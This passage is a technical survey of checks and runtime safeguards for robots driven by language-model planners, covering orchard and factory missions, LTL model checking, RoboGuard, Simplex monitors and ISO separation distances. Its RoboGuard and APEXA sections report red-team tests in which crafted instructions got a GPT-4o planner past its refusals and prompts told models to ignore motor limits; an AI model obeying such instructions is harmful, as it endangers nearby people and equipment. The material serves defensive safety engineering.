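SPINE-HT needs an internet connection only at its base station, where the language model and the optimiser exchange plans. The robots can leave radio range during a mission because each one handles its own navigation and collision avoidance. The orchard robot relies even less on communication because it stores its entire mission on board.

A vehicle that may lose contact needs to have on board at least its current job, the map, positioning, obstacle detection and a way to monitor its energy. It also needs a rule for what to do when the job ends and no new one arrives, such as returning to the charger by a route that no other robot uses. In several of Iannoli's runs, the agent finished the task but failed to land and switch off all the drones. A lost connection could have the same result, so each drone's own autopilot should land it after a set time without instructions.

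The central planner also has to decide what to do when a robot stops reporting. The robot may be working normally in a spot with poor reception, or it may have broken down in the middle of a row. If the planner gives the job to another robot, the two could meet in the row. The cautious choice is to keep the row closed until the robot reports back or a person finds it, and to let the other machines work elsewhere. This delays the job, but few orchard jobs are too urgent to wait an hour.

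### Commercial machines in 2026

The farm products with language models that manufacturers announced in 2026 answer questions and do not drive machines. In September, John Deere (2026) introduced JD, an assistant built into Operations Center, its platform for field and machine data. A farmer can ask JD, for example, how much diesel ploughing used in different years. G4Food's *John Deere lansează un asistent AI gratuit pentru fermieri* reports that Deere released JD on 16 November after tests with US farmers, and that it uses several language models. JD cannot control machines or change their settings. It runs on computers and phones, and Deere plans to add it to the displays in tractor cabs but has not said when.

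AGCO, which makes Fendt tractors, has a similar assistant called Aurora, used by about 570 farmers and dealers. Aurora can also suggest changes to how a farm works. Farmers have time to question such advice before acting on it, but a wrong conclusion about fertiliser could affect a whole season. G4Food notes that Deere has published no figures on the accuracy of JD's analyses of fertiliser, field work and yield.

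Deere's See & Spray sprayers use dozens of cameras and machine-vision software, rather than a language model, to distinguish weeds from the crop as they move and spray only where necessary. According to company figures in SMARTmania's *AI dobyla kanceláře, teď jde na pole. Nový asistent naučil mluvit traktory*, these sprayers covered more than 5 million acres in 2025 and cut the use of one class of herbicides by almost half. A planner that needs four seconds per call, like the block factory's, would be too slow for this work.

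Deere's driverless tractor for tillage also predates language-model planners. The company unveiled it in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. The tractor uses satellite positioning for guidance and cameras to detect obstacles. For fleets, John Deere (2023) released a dispatch tool that sends work orders to an app on the operators' phones. It does part of a fleet manager's job, but people drive the machines.

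Deere is also looking at more general models for robots. In February, John Deere (2026) chose TorqueAGI, a start-up developing a foundation model for robot reasoning and autonomy, as one of five companies in its annual collaboration programme, through which it explores technology that might be useful to its customers. Deere did not mention a product or field trial in the announcement.

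## Checking a plan before it runs

The orchard planner's spatial mistakes went undetected because the only automatic check covered the format of the mission file. Other checks can catch other errors before a machine moves. The table orders them by how much information about the job they need, with examples from a robot that plants beans.

| What the check covers | What the program needs | An error it could catch |
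|---|---|---|
| Form | The list of tasks and their parameters | A row length written as a word instead of a number |
| Preconditions | The current state of the machine | Planting with an empty seeder |
| Order of actions | A statement of the intended order | Driving along the row before lowering the seeder |
| Geometry and resources | A map, and figures for energy and supplies | A row that is longer than the field |
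| Physical consequences | A simulation of the machine and its surroundings | A turn that tips the robot over on a slope |

A schema checks a plan's form, and a filter like the one in the block factory checks preconditions. Engineers can write both once for each machine. A check on the order of steps is harder to set up because the intended order changes with every request.

### Statements about order

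Engineers often write such statements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing sequences of steps. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- *next* p means that p is true at the following step.
- *eventually* p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p *until* q means that q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before it.
- *always* p means that p is true now and at every later step.

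In the block factory, the statement "not Deliver *until* Inspect" would rule out any plan that sends a plate away uninspected.

A model checker like the one in LLM4PLC can test every possible run of a plan against such a statement. A plan without conditions has only one run. Each condition can send the robot down one of two branches, so a plan with five conditions in a row has up to 32 runs. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the run in which it occurs, which shows what to fix.

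### Three models and a model checker

Few growers know temporal logic, so in *As You Wish* a language model writes the statement as well as the mission. The system works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission file, and a program checks its format.
2. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4, which does not see the mission, writes an LTL statement of what the user asked for.
3. A program compares the number of tasks in the two. If they differ, the second copy writes a new statement.
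4. A program called Spot generates sample runs that satisfy the statement.
5. GPT-5, from a different company, reads the request and the sample runs and decides whether they match. If they don't, the second copy of Claude tries again.
6. The model checker SPIN searches the mission for a run that violates the statement. If it finds one, the first copy of Claude rewrites the mission.

All the models share a limit of ten retries per mission. The two copies of Claude exchange only the number of tasks, because the researchers found that sharing even trivial information biased them towards agreement.

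One of the researchers' examples asks the robot to drive to the northernmost tree and take a temperature reading. If the reading is below 30°C, the robot should measure carbon dioxide, and otherwise it should take a thermal picture. The model's statement, with words in place of symbols, was:

```
drive to northernmost tree
AND NEXT (take temperature
     AND NEXT ( (temp < 30  AND NEXT measure CO2)
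             OR (temp >= 30 AND NEXT take thermal picture) ))
```

The statement describes four steps: driving to a tree, taking the temperature, getting the result, and taking the action that depends on that result. Two sequences of these steps satisfy the statement, one for each possible result. GPT-5 might receive the first sequence as "drive to northernmost tree, take temperature, low temperature, measure CO2".

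If the mission file had the two branches swapped, SPIN would find and return a run in which the robot reads 30°C or more and then measures CO2, where the statement requires a thermal picture. Claude would then have to rewrite the mission. But the statement offers little protection against a mission that sends the robot to the wrong tree, because "Drive to northernmost tree" is only a name in it, and the logic contains no coordinates to compare with the map.

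The researchers tested 14 requests five times each on a simulated robot. A run counted as a success if the three models agreed, SPIN found no violation and the mission matched what the user wanted. Explicit requests gave exact conditions such as "less than 30°C", while implicit ones used words such as "low". A conflict means that GPT-5 rejected the sample runs or SPIN found a violation.

| Type of request | Successful runs | Conflicts | Conflicts resolved |
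|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Implicit | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| From farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The system resolved ten of the 16 conflicts without human help, so the checks improved the missions. Vague wording seems to make planning harder. One request with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when worded explicitly and in two of five when worded implicitly, though with so few attempts the difference could be chance. The implicit version failed three times but produced only two conflicts, so in the remaining failure either the models never agreed on the number of tasks or a wrong mission passed every check.

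The farmers' requests came from two farms that grow vegetables such as okra and bitter melon. The researchers collected about 50, kept those that suited the robot's abilities, and published results for four. None of the farmers used conditions, so SPIN had only one run to check for each mission.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in how the system assigns blame. If GPT-5 approves a wrong statement, SPIN will find that a correct mission violates it, and the system will then have Claude rewrite the mission until it matches the wrong statement. The researchers chose a fixed order of blame because the models otherwise kept changing their answers.

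A person can replace GPT-5 as the judge. This may be most useful on a farm, because a grower who cannot read LTL can still read a list of steps. One test request was for "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree, or two readings taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation and Claude produced another, but neither model could determine which one a grower had in mind.

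### A 300-foot row in a 285-foot field

One farmer asked the robot to plant a row 300 feet (91 metres) long, his rough estimate of the length of his field. The field measures about 285 by 275 feet. A robot that followed the order along the longer side would end up at least 15 feet outside the field, where there could be a ditch, a road or a person. The request appears to be the one listed in the results as "Plant 300', skip, plant", which succeeded in all five attempts.

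SPIN found no errors because it can only find differences between the mission and the statement, and there were none. The farmer asked for a 300-foot row, a skipped row and then a second crop, and the mission contained those tasks in that order. The statement came from the farmer's sentence too, so it contained the same 300 feet.

The system also uses a restricted form of LTL, called co-safe LTL, which leaves out *always*. A finite run can prove any co-safe statement true. Once the robot has measured the CO2, for example, nothing it does later can change the fact that "*eventually* measure CO2" was satisfied. No finite run can prove "*always* inside the field", because the robot could still leave at the next step. The researchers chose the restricted form because the judge has to approve or reject complete, finite sample runs. (Normally, "*always* p" can be rewritten as "not *eventually*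 not p", but co-safe LTL allows "not" only in front of single facts, which rules this out.)

The statement lacked the fact "inside the field". Neither the farmer's input nor Claude's output included it, and a program would have to calculate it from the map. Leaving out *always* did not by itself make the mistake undetectable, because a planting mission ends, so a co-safe statement could express the same rule as "inside the field *until* (inside the field and finished)".

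Conventional software should do that calculation. If the longer side runs north to south and the robot starts five feet inside the southern edge, a program adds 300 feet to the starting position and finds that the row ends 20 feet beyond the northern edge. The program should also leave a margin for the machine's size and errors in its position. With a five-foot margin, the longest possible row from this starting point is 275 feet. A 300-foot line would fit along the field's diagonal, which is about 396 feet long, so the program has to compare positions and not just lengths.

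The program would then return an error such as "row 1 ends 20 feet outside the northern boundary; maximum length 275 feet". The planner could shorten the row, but it would be better to ask the farmer, who may have wanted the full length of the field or may know that the map is out of date. The same program would accept another farmer's request for 40 plants in one row, one yard apart, because the row needs 39 gaps of three feet, or 117 feet.

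*As You Wish* recommends rules of this kind, which apply to every mission whatever the user asks for, but the researchers had not yet built them. An engineer can write the boundary check once and test it thoroughly. Its result still depends on an accurate map and the robot's actual starting position. Some of the farm tasks are relative movements such as "drive forward 300 feet", so a ten-foot error in the starting position shifts the whole row by ten feet.

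The program does similar arithmetic for resources, adding up the energy, seed or spray that each task uses and comparing the total with what the robot carries, less a reserve. An orchard robot would still need the online solver described earlier to adjust its route along the way.

### Can models check one another?

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude misreads one request in ten when it writes the mission and one in ten when it writes the statement. If these errors are independent, the mission and the statement will both be wrong for only one request in a hundred, and SPIN will probably still find a difference because the two errors are unlikely to match. But if the same confusing phrase causes both errors, the mission and the statement could contain the same misreading for almost one request in ten.

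As with PLC code, this can happen when one model writes both, as in the orchard system. Using GPT-5, a model from another company, as the judge offers some protection. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and had each model judge wrong answers from all six. Even when the researchers hid which model had written an answer, the models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Questions about medical images are very different from plans for planting beans, but the result supports using a different model as the judge.

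A different model may still miss the same error. The researchers had given the planner the field's dimensions, and GPT-5 receives the same background files when it judges the sample runs. If the listed successes are for this request, GPT-5 approved the 300-foot row five times. Current models are more likely to notice that 300 is more than 285, but a few lines of code can compare the numbers every time, so a farm has no reason to rely on a model for this check.

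The missing boundary was an omission, a kind of error that seems especially hard to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into written chains of reasoning, and both people and language models had the most trouble detecting omissions. Models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question five times. A reviewer can see a contradiction on the page but has to think of a missing rule independently. It might therefore not have helped to have the farmer read the sample runs either, since he believed his field was about 300 feet long.

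Better planners may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which made their wrong answers easy to reject. Stronger solvers made fewer obvious errors, and the checkers accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. A farm that upgrades its planner should get fewer wrong missions, but its checking model may catch a smaller share of them.

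*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. Checking a plan with a language model is easy to set up but guarantees nothing. Model checking, which searches all the states a plan could reach, does guarantee that the plan meets the requirements as formally stated, but the search becomes impractical as plans grow. The number of states rises especially fast for a fleet. If each robot can be in any of 100 places, three robots have a million possible combinations of positions and five have ten billion.

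### RoboGuard's general rules

An alternative is to start with rules that hold for every mission, so that safety does not depend on the user's request. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RoboGuard. The designer writes the rules in ordinary language before the robot starts work. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

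RoboGuard's rules are too vague for a program to test, so a language model, GPT-4o, applies them to the robot's current surroundings. It receives the rules, the list of actions the robot can perform, and a map of the regions and objects the robot has found. If the map contains a construction area, GPT-4o might turn the third rule into the linear temporal logic (LTL) statement "*always* not goto(construction_area)". GPT-4o does this for each rule, and a program joins the results into a single statement.

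In this role, GPT-4o never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot persuade it to ignore a rule. The separation also avoids one of the orchard system's problems. The safety statement comes from the rules and the map, so a farmer's mistaken 300 feet could not end up in it.

Conventional software then converts the robot's plan into a sequence of actions and steps through it to check whether it satisfies the safety statement. If the plan passes, it runs unchanged; otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the statement. Ravichandran and colleagues say the replacement follows the original plan as far as possible, but their published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or falls back on the safety statement alone. A robot whose plan fails the check may therefore be safe without completing any of its job.

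The researchers tested RoboGuard mostly with deliberately harmful instructions, such as entering a prohibited area or blocking an emergency exit. The planner, also based on GPT-4o, refused nearly all of these when asked directly. With instructions designed to get past its refusals, it carried out 92.3% of the unsafe plans in simulation. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal state. All the safe test tasks still succeeded.

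On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard reduced unsafe executions from 100% to zero. The test had only 35 harmful instructions, so the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. One trial also showed why the safety rules have to change during a mission. The robot was told to collide with a person, but its map at first contained no people, and RoboGuard allowed it to explore. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a new rule and blocked the rest of the plan.

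Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan satisfies the safety statement, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee covers only the rules that GPT-4o generates, and the failures in the tests came from missing or unsuitable rules. In some trials, for example, GPT-4o had to recognise that a hammer could also be a weapon. It did better when it reasoned step by step before writing the rules. In one set of environments, removing this reasoning raised the share of unsafe executions from 4.3% to 12.8%.

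The map can also be wrong. If the camera has not detected a person, no rule will include that person. The experiments concentrated on malicious instructions, so the results are encouraging but indirect evidence for farms and factories, where most dangerous plans will be honest mistakes. RoboGuard might also miss the 300-foot row, because its statements refer to named regions and objects, and a command to plant for 300 feet does not name the land beyond the fence.

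### Routes hidden inside an action

A check can also fail because a single action covers steps that the plan doesn't list. Suppose a plan contains only goto(laboratory), and the safety statement prohibits entering the construction area. The plan passes because it never mentions the construction area. But if the shortest way to the laboratory leads through it, the navigation software will take the robot there. On a farm, a check of "drive to tree 40" could similarly miss that the route passes through a row that another machine is spraying.

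In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) present a program of the same name that checks the robot's route as well as the actions listed in the plan. The program needs a description of every route that the navigation software may take for each action. It then searches all combinations of the robot's location, its progress through the plan and the state of the safety rule. The plan passes if no combination breaks the rule; otherwise, GARV returns the unsafe route. It can also look for the shortest safe route, but this helps only if the navigation software can be made to follow it.

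This search is small for a single robot. A map with 100 regions, a rule with two states and a plan of five actions give at most 1,200 combinations (100 × 2 × 6, where the 6 counts the five actions plus the finished plan). In the researchers' tests with maps of this size, the typical check took at most about two milliseconds.

In 28 prepared cases, GARV found all 12 hazards that the researchers had hidden in the routes and gave the right answer in the other 16. Das and colleagues then ran it in 14 cases with the actual RoboGuard software and the planner from the RoboGuard experiments. RoboGuard generated the correct rule about the construction area on all four test maps, but it passed two plans whose routes went through the area. GARV caught both. RoboGuard's proof was still valid for both plans, because the listed actions satisfied the statement.

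Five of the other 12 cases produced no verdict because the planner described an inspection with two values, an object and a question, while RoboGuard's checker expected one. This error of form, the simplest kind in the table, disabled a much more sophisticated check. A system should treat a missing verdict as a failed check and hold the plan.

Das and colleagues also placed a hazard on the shortest route in 30 artificial maps and searched each map under three limits on detour length. GARV found a safe route in 72 of the 90 searches and showed that none existed within the limit in the other 18. Deleting the hazardous region from the map and running an ordinary route planner gave the same answers every time, so the simpler method is the better choice for a farm with a fixed prohibited area. GARV is more useful where a rule depends on what has already happened, such as "do not enter the row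 until the sprayer has left", or where the navigation software can choose among several routes and all of them must be safe.

All these tests used fixed maps on a computer, with no robot. A missing path or an outdated map would make GARV's answer unreliable, and a route that is safe on the map may still be blocked or too muddy to cross.

### Simulating the consequences

Only a model of the physical process can predict whether a valid sequence of actions will overheat a tank or drop a part. Vyas and Mercangöz have built such predictions into two designs for process plants. Both designs send rejected actions back to a language model with an explanation.

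*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) divides the work among five components. One monitors the plant, and when it detects a problem, a second proposes an action. A simulation runs the action, and a validator compares the result with the plant's limits. If the action fails, a reprompter rewrites the instructions to include what went wrong. If no action passes, a fixed retry limit and a fallback, like those described earlier, end the cycle.

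The first test examined this correction cycle without the physics. The researchers generated random state machines with between four and 25 states and asked for a path from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o found a valid path on the first attempt in 93% of cases on average, and GPT-4o-mini in 84%. Both always succeeded within five further attempts. A small Llama model succeeded in only 30% of the largest cases, partly because the models often proposed a rejected path again. Ordinary search software would solve all of these problems almost instantly, so the test is evidence for the correction cycle, not for using a language model to find the path.

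In the second test, a language model had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters, one of them cooled by a fan, at a target. It was compared with a PID controller, the standard industrial method, which adjusts the power according to the temperature error. In simulation, the average error was 0.21 degrees for the PID controller, 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.82 for GPT-4o. On the physical heaters, it was 0.76 for the PID controller and 1.03 for GPT-3.5. The abstract describes the performance as similar, but in simulation the best language model's error was about three times the PID controller's.

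The language models were also poor substitutes for the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's temperature forecast with the solution of the heat equations. Between the third and the thirtieth second, the temperature should have risen by about half a degree, but the model predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees, and its forecast was 3.3 degrees too high by the end. Some of its calculations left out heat lost to the surroundings. A conventional simulation should therefore make the prediction, with the language model receiving only the result.

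Their earlier paper, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, tested a simpler arrangement with an operator, a validator and a reprompter. For 40 minutes, the operator model had to switch a heater on below 25°C and off above 27°C. The rule was simple enough to put in the validator's instructions, so the system had no separate simulation.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct after reprompting | Time outside 25–27°C |
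|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 15.8 min |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 90.0% | 15.5 min |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 19.6 min |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 96.1% | 22.3 min |

Reprompting helped the weaker models most, but none reached 100% on a rule that an ordinary thermostat follows without error. Better decisions also did not mean better temperature control. The researchers attribute this to delay, because the heater stayed in its previous state while the model was working. Delay could explain the result for GPT-4, which made a decision only about every 19 seconds, but not why GPT-4o, the fastest and most accurate of the four, stayed in range for less time than GPT-4o-mini. A thermostat would also have overshot, since the heater stays warm after it switches off, but the paper gives no thermostat figures.

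*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that test model-written robot programs in simulation and repair them before use. In one system, ASPIRE, detailed feedback from each run and a library of earlier solutions raised the success rate on a set of simulated handling tasks from 14% to 62%. But researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the real robot.

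Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran their missions in a simulator, but a simulated robot can drive past the edge of a field without any visible problem unless the simulation includes a fence or a program checks the robot's position. Language models that judge success from images are not yet dependable. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 such models in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures correctly identified. Fixed tests can also be wrong. In one analysis of failed runs, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction had omitted or contradicted.

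A check can also be out of date before the plan runs. On Vyas and Mercangöz's physical heaters, each cycle of proposing and checking took 34 seconds on average, while each action was meant to last 30. The temperatures kept changing while the model worked, and the conflicting readings led to further rounds of correction. In the simulated version, the process paused during each cycle, which took 12 seconds. A plant that cannot pause therefore needs a second check when the command arrives, as with the precondition filter, and should discard the plan if the state has changed too much. Once the action has started, a runtime monitor is responsible for stopping it.

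## Keeping motion safe while a plan runs

A plan can pass every check and still become dangerous a few seconds later, because the world may no longer match the description the checks used. A technician may step into the cell to pick up a dropped part, a workpiece may slip in the gripper and stick out further than the route allows for, or a shower may turn the firm track between the trees to mud.

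Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no better check could remove this problem, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's instructions before the robot senses anything. It needs sensor readings from just before the robot acts to tell whether the site is fit for the job, and positions and speeds during the movement to predict a collision. They therefore propose three layers of checks, each designed on the assumption that the one before it worked. If each layer works on 99% of missions, all three work on at least 97% (3 × 0.99 − 2).

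Bensalem and colleagues support this with an argument, not an experiment, and acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well for language models. The part that protects people should also depend as little as possible on the earlier layers, because a robot that stops in time only when its plan is sensible gives no protection against a bad plan.

### Protection that ignores the plan

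Engineers build this protection into separate hardware and safety-rated controllers, which act on measurements whatever the planner has decided. For factory robots, the main reference is ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot safety standard that deals with complete robot cells, published as ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Common measures include:

- **Interlocks.** An interlock prevents motion unless some condition holds, such as a closed guard door. After a protective stop, a restart interlock keeps the machine still until a person resets it.
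- **Monitored standstill.** The robot keeps its power but must not move, and a safety function removes the power if it does.
- **Speed monitoring.** A safety function stops the robot if it exceeds a set speed. The standard's "reduced speed" is at most 250 millimetres per second.
- **Force limiting.** The robot may touch a person, but too slowly and gently to injure them.

The previous edition generally required safety functions to reach performance level d, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2025 edition has a binding table of minimum levels for particular functions. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A planner that makes a call every four seconds makes 900 an hour, so even if one in a thousand were dangerous, it would make almost one dangerous call an hour.

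The new edition also requires checksums and safeguards against unauthorised changes to a safety function's settings. This matters for planners that can write any value on an OPC UA server, like the one described earlier. If the maximum speed were one of those values, a planner that misunderstood a request could raise it.

Force limits depend on the part of the body, and the standard lists values for 29 regions. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how to turn such a limit into a maximum speed, by treating the body part as a spring that must absorb the energy of the impact:

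v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body)

F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the masses are those effectively moving at the point of contact. With illustrative values of 280 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the body, the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second. If the arm picks up a heavy part and its effective mass rises to 40 kilograms, the limit falls to 0.40 metres per second. The safety controller therefore needs the correct payload, which should come from a source other than the planner. The formula assumes a blunt contact, so the limit gives little assurance of safety if the planner has had the robot pick up a knife.

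ISO 10218 covers workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. An open field usually doesn't, so a farm robot needs different equipment to provide similar protection. A boundary monitor checks the robot's measured position against a stored map, allowing for position error and stopping distance, and brakes before the robot can leave the field. It would have stopped the robot with the 300-foot row at the edge of the field, even though the plan had passed every check. Obstacle detection covers things that aren't on the map, such as a person or a parked trailer, but crops and dust can hide them.

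### The Simplex design

Stopping at a fixed limit is enough for some machines, but others need active control to reach a safe state. Simplex, a design from control engineering, is meant for such cases. An untrusted controller, which performs well but offers no guarantees, normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches control to a simple trusted controller when it detects danger. In a factory or on a farm, the language model and all the software that carries out its plans can serve as the untrusted controller.

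The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. Before each new command, the monitor should therefore check that the controller could recover from every state the machine could reach before the next check.

Suppose an orchard robot drives towards a fence at 2 metres per second and must stop at a line one metre before it. The trusted controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop the robot (v²/2a). If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the trusted controller at least 2.2 metres before the line. If a language model did the monitoring and took four seconds per check, it would have to switch at least 10 metres before the line.

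*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents two physical examples. In one, a neural network controls a motor to keep a pendulum balanced upright, with a standard controller as backup. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculates an instability index from the angles and speeds of the pendulum and its arm. The backup can recover the balance while the index is below 1. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the backup, and it returns control to the neural network only when the index falls below 0.1, so that the two don't keep alternating. The monitor also switches to the backup if the neural network's output arrives late.

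The researchers left out the next-state prediction. Their estimate of R was cautious, and the pendulum never jumped past the real limit in their tests. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a builder of heavy machinery should include it.

The other example is a small rover that drives down a corridor. Its monitor uses a laser scanner and defines three zones around the rover. The monitor limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle is in the outermost zone and to 1 metre per second when it is in the middle zone. If an obstacle enters the innermost zone, the monitor stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within the scanner's 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the neural network's speed commands. The monitor slowed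 the rover, which finished the course without a collision.

The zones at the sides were too small to protect the rover at every speed. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because larger ones would have caused constant false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor. They justified the size by citing the neural network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second, so the protection at the sides depended partly on the untrusted controller. The simulated attack removed that limit, and one successful run does not show that the side zones were adequate at twice the normal limit.

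### Control barriers

A Simplex monitor leaves the untrusted controller alone until it has to take over. A control barrier instead corrects the commands gradually. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may then issue only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The nearer the machine is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach it. If the condition always holds, h can never fall faster than h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

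For the orchard robot, let h be the distance to the stop line. Driving towards the line at speed v reduces h at the same rate, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ at 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 metres per second at 4 metres from the line, 1 at 2 metres, and 0.5 at 1 metre. If a skill commands 1.5 metres per second at 2 metres from the line, the barrier reduces the speed to 1. The skill can continue, and the planner can be written and run without any information about the barrier.

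The guarantee assumes that the robot can slow down as fast as the condition requires. At 4 metres, this means braking at 1 metre per second squared, the most the robot can do on dry ground. If rain and a downhill slope reduce this to 0.3, the robot needs 6.7 metres to stop and ends up 1.7 metres beyond the fence. The engineer can avoid this by including the stopping distance in h, but must base that distance on the braking the ground actually allows. The robot can estimate this by braking gently while still far from the fence.

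### How far away a person must be

A person moves too, so a robot near people needs more room than one near a fence. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the usual formula, which comes from the specification ISO/TS 15066:

S = v(h)·(T(r) + T(s)) + v(r)·T(r) + S(s) + C + Z(d) + Z(r)

v(h) and v(r) are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. T(r) is the time the system takes to react, T(s) is the time the robot then needs to stop, and S(s) is the distance it travels while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the distance formulas from the specification into its Annex L.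 ISO lists that annex as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it.

The table applies the formula to a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. These values are illustrative, although safety engineers normally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

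| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks during reaction and stopping | 0.64 m | 6.88 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 4.00 m |
| The robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **11.23 m** |

The second column gives the distance needed if the system has to wait for a language model before it brakes. The distance grows from about one metre to more than eleven, which is longer than many robot cells, and each further second adds 2.6 metres. If the four seconds are added to the original 0.1, the total is 11.49 metres. Even these distances are too short, because four seconds is an average from the block factory and the formula requires the longest possible reaction time. If a cloud service sometimes fails to answer, the reaction time has no upper limit, so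 no distance would be safe.

The language model must stay out of the path from the sensor to the brakes. It can choose the next skill, request a lower speed or send the robot to another station while people are nearby. If it responds late or not at all, the robot must still stop in time. The model also should not be able to cancel a stop or shorten the protected distance.

Artificial intelligence can still help set the distance in advance. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera and image-recognition software to record where people walked at two working robot cells over several shifts. A large protective zone allows the robot to work fast, but people passing by keep stopping it. A smaller zone causes fewer stops, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder, and a heavy payload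 limits how hard it can brake. The software replayed the recorded walks against several possible zones and recommended the one that lost the least production time.

The recommended distance in one cell was 1.435 metres instead of 1.744. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but the companies' data are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much of the increase came from the new zones. The safety arrangement is more convincing, because a safety engineer had to approve each change and the camera had no connection to the robot's controller or its protective stop. A recognition error could lead to a poor recommendation, but it could not prevent a stop. The researchers found no further companies to take part, partly because a changed zone requires a new risk assessment.

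Another way to lose less production is to adjust the robot's speed continuously. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies a control barrier to the distance between a person and a robot arm. Its barrier function, h, is the closest the two would get if the robot started an emergency stop now, minus a required minimum of 0.25 metres. The controller recalculates h 500 times a second from the person's measured position, speed and acceleration. If it finds no command that satisfies the barrier condition, it brakes the arm as hard as it can.

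They compared this with a standard method that assumes the person is always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With their values, the standard method limits the robot to about 1.0 metre per second when the person is 1.5 metres away, 0.56 at one metre, and almost zero at half a metre. In a simulation of just over four hours, the robot completed 41 laps of its task with the standard method and 994 with the simpler of two barrier controllers.

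That controller often moved the arm far off its path to avoid the person, and the arm could then hit something else. A second version keeps the arm close to its path. It reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e arm. Both versions gain speed by replacing a worst-case assumption with a measurement, so the protection depends on tracking the person correctly. Parma and colleagues note that certified tracking systems have begun to reach the market.

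### Fixed checks before a motor command

Equipment can also need protection from commands that are wrong from the start. At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *APEXA*, describe a language-model agent that analyses X-ray data and can also move the motors of the measuring equipment. The program that passes commands to the motors first runs five fixed checks:

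1. Has the motor reached a limit switch?
2. Is the target position within the permitted range?
3. Is the move longer than half of that range?
4. Is the speed within its limits?
5. If the motor is to run continuously, is the duration short enough?

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios that should end in a refusal, such as a command to ignore the limits and move to position 999. They ran each one with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a simulated motor controller. With the five checks, none of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules were only instructions in the prompt, 15 did, and every model failed at least once. In nine of those 15, a single move was too long, and in four, the target was outside the permitted range.

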